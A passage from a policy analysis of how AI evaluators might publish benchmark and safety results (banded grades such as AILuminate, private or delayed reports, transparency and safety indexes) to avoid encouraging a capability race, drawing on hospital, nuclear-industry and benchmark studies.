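Blum and Hardt also suggest using the Ladder to assign ranks, with one copy of the method for each rank, so that a newcomer has to beat the current holder by the full step. In the earlier tuning example, each point costs $1 million and first place is worth $6 million more than second. With a 2-point step, B would need a score just over 73 to overtake A, which would cost about $3 million and still be worth doing. With a 5-point step, overtaking A would cost more than $6 million, so neither developer would have a reason to start tuning. But the same step would deny first place to a system that really was 4 points better than A's.

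A place-holding Ladder also rewards haste, which is a drawback for an evaluator worried about racing. If A and B build equally good systems, the one that submits first keeps the higher place. Blum and Hardt wondered whether requiring a significant improvement would encourage better submissions, but their experiments did not test this.

Extra accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that a reliable contest needs something like the Ladder, but calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. It would be hard to guard in this way against a developer with 27 private versions, as Meta had on LM Arena.

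### AILuminate's five grades

The most developed banded report on AI systems is AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons produced after its anonymised trial. It tests a chat model with 12,000 private prompts in each language it covers and counts the answers that break its safety standard. MLCommons then compares the model with a reference built from the two safest small models that anyone can download. It also publishes another 12,000 prompts for practice.

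| Grade | Unsafe answers | If the reference gives 2% unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | Under 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 6% |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 named systems from 2024 and lists them alphabetically within each grade. None was Excellent, 4 were Very Good, 8 Good, 2 Fair and 1 Poor. By the measure used for the six developers, the grades carry 1.64 bits of information, while a full ranking would carry 3.91. Much of the loss comes from giving eight systems the same grade, Good. With a reference rate of 2 per cent, one of those eight could give almost three times as many unsafe answers as another. MLCommons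 warns that the choice of prompts, errors by the automated judge and variation in a system's answers make the results substantially uncertain, which is a good reason to avoid decimals.

Two of Mistral's models appear on the list twice, graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter that checks their output. The list does not show whether Mistral added the filter to improve its grade, but it does show how a developer could cross the edge between Fair and Good, and in this case doing so makes the product safer. Pressure to cross an edge does far less harm when the public wants developers to compete over the quality being graded.

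If small models become safer and MLCommons updates the reference, a system can drop from Good to Fair without changing. Law schools had the same experience when their rivals improved. A fixed standard, such as the 0.1 per cent line for Excellent, avoids this problem.

MLCommons allows companies to advertise an AILuminate grade if they also give the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date they looked up the result. Twelve of the fifteen systems were graded Good or better, so companies could advertise a respectable result for most of them but could not claim that any ranked first.

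Good grades can also reassure buyers too much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models scored Good or Very Good on safety in normal use, but that every model tested became less safe when someone tried to get around its safeguards. A buyer worried about deliberate misuse needs the second result, which the first test can't provide however its scores are banded.

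Other evaluators still prefer exact figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covered 78 models in late 2026, gives the chance that a single attack breaks a named model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The figure was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A band wide enough to include both figures would have hidden this fourfold difference.

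### Capability thresholds as bands

Developers already sort their own systems into capability bands. For example, the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework sets two thresholds, "high" and "critical", for each dangerous capability it tracks. By Blackwell's reasoning, if the measurement is reliable, an exact score doesn't improve a decision that depends only on which side of a threshold a system falls.

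The thresholds mostly describe what a system could help someone do, which a single test score cannot settle. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out. The fictional official could adopt a similar rule by extending the checks to any system with more than a 5 per cent chance of having a true score above 60. On a 500-task test, the checks would then cover scores above about 56 per cent, which would include a system at 58 but still not E.

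A developer gains when its model crosses into a better grade, but it may have to stop work if the model crosses into a band that triggers precautions, such as "critical". It therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to interpret an ambiguous result as just below the threshold. This risk is greater when the developer both sets the threshold and runs the test. An outside evaluator could at least check the testing.

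The incentive may also be the opposite when the developer announces the result. OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra was a safety warning, but investors and rivals could also read it as news that OpenAI had built something unusually capable, much as the rival reads a warning in Ding's model. If several developers publish their ratings against similar thresholds, readers can use them as a very coarse leaderboard by seeing who crossed each threshold first.

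## Limiting who sees the results and when

An evaluator can also keep the names, scores and order unchanged but limit who reads the report. In the fictional example, it could send the full table only to the official. The official would lose no information, and investors and journalists would have no ranking to react to, but the customer choosing between B and D would learn nothing.

There are several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

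| Who receives the results | Who loses information | Pressure this removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, for its own system only | Officials, customers, investors, rivals | Outside rewards for a high place; news of rivals' scores | The developer's wish to beat its own score |
| A government office | Customers, investors, all the developers | The same | Official decisions that depend on the score |
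| All the developers, in confidence | Officials, customers, investors | Outside rewards for a high place | Each developer's knowledge of its place |
| The public, after six months | Everyone, for six months | Publicity at a system's launch | Reputation in the longer run |
| The public, in summary | Customers, and anyone who wants to question one developer | Outside rewards for any single developer | Investors' interest in the whole industry |

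Sending the table only to the six developers may be the worst choice for an evaluator worried about racing. Customers and investors can't reward A for its one-point lead, but B learns exactly how far behind it is, which may be enough to make its managers react. If each developer receives only its own score, B has to guess A's score and may guess too high.

### Public and private reports on hospitals

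Hospitals provide the most direct tests of whether publicity adds pressure. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care together, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report graded each hospital on deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. It listed the best hospitals first, and the local newspaper carried a copy.

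Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the other 98 general hospitals in the state. They randomly assigned the 98 to receive a private report on their own performance or no report, and surveyed all three groups about nine months later. Their follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), covered results after two years.

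| Outcome | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement projects in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement projects in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that still had the worst grade two years later | 1 of 8 | about two-thirds of 15 | slightly fewer than two-thirds of 12 |

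Managers of hospitals with poor public grades expected the report to hurt their image but not to drive patients away. Hibbard and colleagues indeed found no shift towards better-rated hospitals, and only 10 per cent of the people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital within two years. But just after publication, 63 per cent of those who had come across the report could name a lower-rated hospital, compared with 40 per cent of people surveyed before it came out.

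Patients in that part of Wisconsin could not easily switch hospitals, because more than 85 per cent of the doctors each worked with only one. AI customers can often change models in minutes, so a public report could threaten a developer's sales as well as its image. Keeping results private would then remove more pressure on developers than it did on the Wisconsin hospitals.

The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, and the Alliance may already have made them more attentive to quality. The hospitals also reported their own projects. In one two-year analysis that adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by about the same amount, and both groups improved more than hospitals with no report. The advantage of publicity reappeared only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose grade had fallen. The evidence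 that publicity led hospitals to start more projects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved care.

The private reports also contained less information than the public ones about how other hospitals had performed. Their weaker effect could come partly from managers not knowing how their hospitals compared, so the study doesn't show what happens when institutions see a full ranking privately.

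### Why the Ontario trial found less

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomized trial with 86 hospital organisations in Ontario. About half had their results published in January 2004 and the rest in September 2005. The report cards covered 12 measures of care for heart attacks and 6 for heart failure, such as whether patients received aspirin soon after arriving.

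Early publication did not significantly improve care. Hospitals whose results were published early gave recommended heart-attack care 1.5 percentage points more often than the others, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to 5.1. For heart failure the difference was 0.6 points. But 30-day deaths after heart attacks were 2.5 points lower in the early group (interval 0.1 to 4.9). This could be chance, because deaths were one of many secondary outcomes and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes may together have reduced deaths.

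The Wisconsin and Ontario results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Wisconsin's main finding was about improvement projects, and Ontario's results on those were similar. In Ontario, 73 per cent of the early hospitals said they had started work on heart-attack care in response to the report, compared with 47 per cent of the late ones. These hospitals chose different problems to fix, so the average across all the measures barely changed.

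The comparison groups also differed. Ontario's late hospitals knew their report was coming, and more than 100 television, radio and newspaper stories covered the early one. Several late hospitals began to make improvements before they received their results. The trial therefore compared early publication with later publication, and expecting a public report may have affected both groups. The published data were also roughly three to five years old, which gave managers an easy excuse to ignore them.

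In *Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment*, a Quebec trial of private reports alone, Beck, Richard and colleagues sent confidential report cards to 38 hospitals in 2002 and to 38 others 14 months later. Each card compared the hospital with the provincial average and showed the spread of results across the other hospitals without naming them. The main measure was the share of older heart-attack patients who filled a prescription for beta-blockers, drugs that reduce strain on the heart. This was 74 per cent in the early group and 76 per cent in the late group, and they found no benefit on any other measure.

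Private feedback can work better than it did in Quebec, where hospitals got a single package in the post. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarises a review of 140 randomized trials, which found a median improvement of 4.3 percentage points in how often health workers followed recommended practice. The effect was larger when a supervisor or colleague delivered the feedback, when it came more than once, and when it included targets and a plan.

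Publishing results does not guarantee pressure either. From 2002, England publicly rated each ambulance service from zero to three stars, based partly on whether it reached 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only three English services met that target in the year to March 2001, but 26 of 31 did four years later. Wales had the same target and published its figures without star ratings. It missed the target and lowered it to 60 per cent. English managers also feared losing their jobs, and Bevan and Hamblin accept that the ratings encouraged gaming, so reputation doesn't explain the whole difference.

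The weak effects of private reports are disappointing for patients but fairly encouraging for an evaluator who wants to inform AI developers without pushing them to score higher. However, publicity in these studies mainly moved institutions that had done badly and wanted to escape the shame. In New York, hospitals that a public report on heart surgery identified as poor performers took action, while most of the others made little use of the data. A and B have nothing to be ashamed of and are competing for first place, so the hospital studies are a poor guide to how strongly publicity affects that kind of competition.

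### What nuclear executives see

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a much stronger example of private pressure. American electricity companies founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards above the legal minimum. In 1991 it evaluated each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The public does not see the evaluations.

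The companies' chief executives do discuss the evaluations. Claims Journal (2010) reported that they had to attend a meeting where the heads of poorly performing plants had to explain their problems to the others and say how they planned to fix them. Members can also compare their plants' data with the rest of the industry's, as an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

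Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear station but was less clear about its coal-fired plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. In the terms used in the feedback trials, the executives received repeated, face-to-face feedback from colleagues and had to bring a plan.

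American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time in the three years before 2010. Industry officials credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of the improvement. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no outside group to compare them with, and government regulation and operating experience probably helped too. Still, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This evidence suggests that companies respond to comparisons even when the public can't see them.

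The pressure works partly because each company depends on the others being safe. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that an industry tends to police itself when one company's mistake would damage every company in it, though it insisted that government oversight was still necessary. Secrecy doesn't remove the financial stakes, because insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

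AI developers could hold similar meetings, but the effect would depend on what they compared. A nuclear executive wants the worst plant in the country to improve, because an accident there could close every plant. A's managers have no such reason to want B's system to become more capable. If chief executives met once a year to see who was ahead on capability, they might feel just as much pressure, but to race.

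INPO's confidentiality has also left the public less informed about safety problems. The NRC normally publishes a notice when it learns of a problem that could affect the safety of several plants. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that over two years the NRC had decided not to issue about 12 notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned faulty pressure-relief valves at three plants. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen. As a result, the public did not learn that the regulator considered these problems important enough for a notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problem.

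Membership is voluntary, and newer companies are less keen to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit. An AI scheme that relied on a sense of shared danger could have the same difficulty recruiting new developers with little reputation to lose.

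### How governments have kept AI results private

The UK's AI Security Institute combined two of the options in the table during its first two years. It reported mainly to government, and it gave each developer findings about its own model to help the developer assess and improve safety. Customers saw only the findings that the institute chose to publish.

Nobody has measured whether this reduced racing, and doing so would be hard because public leaderboards were ranking the same companies throughout. The institute said it published more in December 2025 because the pace of development was so extraordinary that the public needed accessible information about it. This suggests that an evaluator may find confidentiality much harder to defend once its results show something people would want to prepare for.

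In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government private access to examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

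In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the government treats developers equally, or what test result would delay a model's release.

A government can hide a test score more easily than it can hide its response to the score. Everyone could see that Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Rivals and investors could guess that officials thought the models unusually powerful, but no published result confirmed or corrected that guess. As with the warnings in Ding's model, a restriction meant to make people safer may lead a rival to believe it is behind.

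The voluntary part could also encourage racing. A 30-day wait does not change who comes first if every developer observes it, but if B can decline and release its system immediately, A may lose a month by cooperating. The government's power over exports may be enough to discourage B from doing this, but a rule that applied to everyone would remove the temptation.

### Publishing later

Delaying publication of the scores keeps the public record complete while making a lead less valuable on launch day. Suppose the six developers again release their systems two months apart, in the order F, E, D, B, C, A, and the evaluator publishes each score six months after release. Developer A overtakes B in month 10, but the evaluator's list shows D in first place until month 12 and B until month 16, so A could hardly use the list in its launch advertising.

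This list would badly mislead the customer unless the evaluator clearly dated every result. Officials and people who defend computer systems would also lose time. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, as the UK institute estimated in 2025, a six-month-old figure is about 40 per cent too low. The evaluator can avoid most of this harm by giving officials and defenders the results immediately and delaying only the public version.

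Late results may also attract less attention, even when they are just as informative. Ontario's second report card came out with no press release and got no media coverage. Less attention would suit an evaluator trying to avoid a public contest, but not one trying to hold a developer to account for weak safeguards.

A short delay can improve accuracy. The first group of Ontario hospitals received their data about three months before the public did, so that they could check it. Hibbard and colleagues suggested a round of private reporting before public reporting, because the hospitals in the public report had reacted with anger and distrust. A similar delay would give an AI developer time to point out a faulty test, but also to prepare a flattering announcement.

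Delaying results, like leaving them unranked or anonymous, is most useful when the test questions are private or the system is unreleased, because nobody else can then publish a ranking on the first day.

### Goodwill, leaks and announcements

An evaluator needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased system. If the results go only to the developer, nobody else can tell whether the evaluator softened a finding to keep its access. Even an honest evaluator might stop proposing the tests that cause the most trouble.

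Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that organisations with private tests often sell access or advice, and may shape the tests to favour paying clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what a test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid. An evaluator with confidential results could publish the same information, and could also announce in advance who will receive the results and when they will become public. A developer would then find it harder to negotiate over an embarrassing result.

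Confidential results can also leak, and the leaker chooses which ones. Altman's "code red" memo to OpenAI's staff reached The Wall Street Journal, so a table shared by six companies would probably not stay secret for long. If B sees that A did badly on one test, B has an obvious reason to tell a reporter about only that test.

Developers can mislead people without leaking anything about a rival, by publishing only their own best scores. Suppose the evaluator divides its 500 tasks equally among four subjects and privately sends B its four scores. If B's true level is 70 per cent in every subject, its best score will still be about 74 per cent on average, because of luck, and B can publish only that one. The evaluator could prevent this by making developers agree that if they publish any of their results, it may publish the rest.

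If independent results stay private, most people will read the developers' announcements instead, and developers already choose which benchmarks to highlight. A developer could even use a confidential test as publicity by truthfully announcing that a government had examined its model before release. An evaluator that had promised confidentiality could not add that the model had done badly.

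## Comparing safety and transparency instead of capability

An evaluator can also keep the ranked list, the names and the exact scores, but rank developers on safety or transparency instead of capability. If the list ranked the six fictional developers by how well their systems resist misuse, A and B would have a reason to compete over safeguards. Press coverage and the embarrassment of coming second would then encourage caution instead of haste. Two groups have scored AI companies on safety or transparency for several years, so there is some evidence of how companies react.

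### The race to the top

Supporters of this idea call it a "race to the top". One company adopts a costly precaution and shows that it can still do business. Customers, recruits and regulators begin to expect the precaution, and rivals copy it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the idea's best-known advocate, said in an interview that his company had "often caused the other companies to follow us" on safety, and that it sometimes follows them (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

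Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides Anthropic's founding argument into two halves. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not cautious companies build it, so they should stay at the frontier. The second is that competition on safety will then lead their rivals to improve too. Dubach thinks the first half has held up much better than the second. The two are also in some tension, because a company that must stay at the frontier to have influence has to keep up with its rivals in capability.

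Outsiders can't easily see what precautions developers take, and a public ranking could help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to counter commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

A small addition to the 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how strong this pressure would have to be. Suppose that every team, win or lose, also receives r × s from its reputation, where s is its safety level and r is the value of a perfect safety record as a share of the value of winning. If no team knows any capability, each chooses

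s = µ/(en) + µr/e

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent without the reward and 10 per cent when r is 0.1. It reaches zero when r is about 0.17, so a good reputation would have to be worth a sixth as much as winning. Close rivals who know each other's positions would probably need a larger reward, because they have more to gain from cutting precautions.

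### Three editions of a transparency index

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products build on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from a team led by Stanford researchers, scored 10 companies that develop them on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including training data, computing power, risk tests and the model's users. The team searched for public information and let each company contest its score. The average score was 37 out of 100.

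The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same questions but asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen of the 19 companies approached did so, and the average score rose to 58. Information that companies had not previously made public accounted for 14.2 points of that average.

The average then fell to 41 in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025).

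| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 17-point fall overstates the decline. The nine companies in the table that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by only 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. Most of the rest of the drop came from changes in which companies the team scored. For example, a project that had scored 85 left the index, and xAI and Midjourney joined with scores of 14 each.

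Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Only 7 of the 23 companies it approached sent reports. The team compiled reports on six others, which scored about half as high as the companies' own, partly because it could not find information that those six had never published.

Some companies became more secretive, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Ten companies that sent no report, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. A developer that expects to do badly can therefore sometimes avoid the ranking by declining to take part.

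### Whether the index made companies more open

Bommasani and colleagues thought the index had probably contributed to the improvement in 2024, but called it "notoriously difficult" to explain why companies change their behaviour. All eight companies they had scored in 2023 improved, by 19 points on average. But the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only 1 point less than those eight. If a public score in 2023 had pushed companies to disclose more, the newcomers should have scored much lower. Asking companies to fill in a report may instead have raised everyone's score. This comparison is weak evidence because four of the newcomers released open models, whose developers tend to score higher, and all six knew that a ranking was coming.

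Bommasani and colleagues also describe a more encouraging case. In 2017, researchers found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those first found at the other three companies. Five companies are a small sample, but this is fairly good evidence that publishing results by company name can lead developers to fix a specific fault.

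Disclosing information can harm a company more than fixing a fault does. Details about training data can help copyright holders sue, and Google told the team that figures on computing power could reveal its methods to competitors. The index also gives a point for publishing a roadmap of future models, which nine companies did. A transparency ranking can therefore reward developers for revealing their progress to rivals. A company could also earn most of the points while cutting its safety tests.

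Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences in scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Customers seem to influence that choice. In 2024, some developers told the team they took part because customers had asked about transparency. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. IBM, which scored 95 points, advertises its models as trustworthy for business use.

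Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This is plausible and resembles the hospital studies, in which publicity mainly affected the poor performers. If they are right, a transparency ranking would be better at setting a minimum standard than at starting a race to the top.

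### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute grades precautions more directly. For the fourth and latest edition of its grades, in July 2026, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling much more capable systems. The experts gave a letter grade for each area they reviewed, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where A+ is 4.3.

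| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's lower grade means little by itself, because the company scored only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts had graded each area, raising three of OpenAI's 30 grades by one step would have kept it at C+.

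Meta failed outright in the first edition in 2024 but has since improved and published a more detailed safety framework. The index may have helped, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI published or updated frameworks too.

More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Three of seven answered in mid-2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and five of nine did in 2026. Between those surveys, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta started answering and xAI stopped. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so it raises a company's grade slightly without making its systems safer.

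The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the report as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

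This is the strongest evidence against the race to the top. The four companies with the best grades all backed away from a precaution that directly limits racing, and Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. The companies might have backed away further without the index, but it did not put enough pressure on them to keep their promises.

### What the grades can miss

The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on public information, cannot check companies' claims and sometimes cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For the eight companies in both its 2026 safety index and the 2025 transparency index, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.79 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The safety grades may therefore partly measure openness, although the correlation may also arise because careful companies are more open.

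A company can improve its grade by writing better documents. The Stanford HAI report for 2026 warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Transparency scores have a similar weakness. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks, which takes much less work than testing for them, but only 4 had published evaluations of how people could deliberately misuse the models.

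The experts apply no fixed weights to the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company therefore cannot do what law schools did and work backwards from a formula, but it also cannot tell which improvement would raise its grade most. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a careful company that opposes the ban would lose credit because of its policy views.

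A single overall grade also hides large differences. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with the experts' criticism of its military work. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely individual models behave in use.

The institute chose the companies partly by their positions on LM Arena. DeepSeek was outside the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced AI. A developer that slowed down for safety could therefore eventually lose its place in the safety ranking.

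### Safety scores that rise with capability

Testing the systems themselves avoids relying on documents, but some safety tests mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

The study combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. It put the benchmarks on a common scale and used the weighted combination that best captured how the models differed, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. It then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

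| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 78.7 per cent means that the more capable of two randomly chosen models also gets the better safety score about 80 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 62.1 per cent, this happens about 72 per cent of the time, and with no correlation it would happen 50 per cent of the time.

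Both tests measure how much people like a model's answers, or how much an AI judge expects them to. Ren and colleagues included them because AI companies often treat satisfying human preferences as part of alignment, meaning getting systems to do what their operators intend. People predictably prefer answers from more capable models. Chatbot Arena is the old name of LM Arena, so an evaluator that ranked "alignment" this way would be relabeling an existing capability contest.

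Later results show that not all safety measures correlate with capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report, for example, resistance to attack was almost unrelated to capability. An evaluator that wants to reward caution therefore has to check each test for this correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend. A low correlation is not enough, because a system that refuses every request would do well on many safety tests without being useful.

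### Printing capability and safeguards together

An evaluator could also publish both kinds of result in one table. Suppose the evaluator tries to misuse each of the six fictional systems and records how often the safeguards hold.

| Developer | Tasks solved | Misuse attempts blocked | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 60% | 65.5 (5th) |
| B | 70% | 85% | 77.5 (1st) |
| C | 64% | 90% | 77.0 (2nd) |
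| D | 63% | 70% | 66.5 (4th) |
| E | 52% | 95% | 73.5 (3rd) |
| F | 41% | 80% | 60.5 (6th) |

A drops from first place to fifth. The official learns that A and D are both above 60 per cent on capability and have the weakest safeguards, so they need the extra checks most. A customer can see that B is almost exactly as capable as A and much harder to misuse.

However, the average creates a new contest. B leads C by only half a point, and the winner depends on the weights. A comes first only if safeguards count for less than about 4 per cent. B leads between about 4 and 55 per cent, C between about 55 and 71 per cent, and E above that. An average also lets a developer make up for weak safeguards with a more capable system, so B could protect its lead by investing in capability.

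Sorting by safeguards alone would prevent this. The evaluator could list the four systems above 60 per cent in the order C, B, D, A and leave out their exact capability scores. A could then not move up the list by building a more capable system, and the official would still know which systems to check. But customers could look up capability on another leaderboard, so developers would still compete on capability as well as on safeguards.

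No study seems to have tested whether readers of AI results pay attention to both columns. The studies of college lists and Energy Star labels suggest that many might not. Developers' announcements also draw attention to capability. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published capability results for their main model, but only 4 published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out.

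Even readers who notice a low safety score may not act on it, and nobody appears to have measured whether an AI company loses sales or staff because of one. Business buyers have the clearest reason to care, because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. A developer that earns most of its money from consumers may lose very little from a low score.
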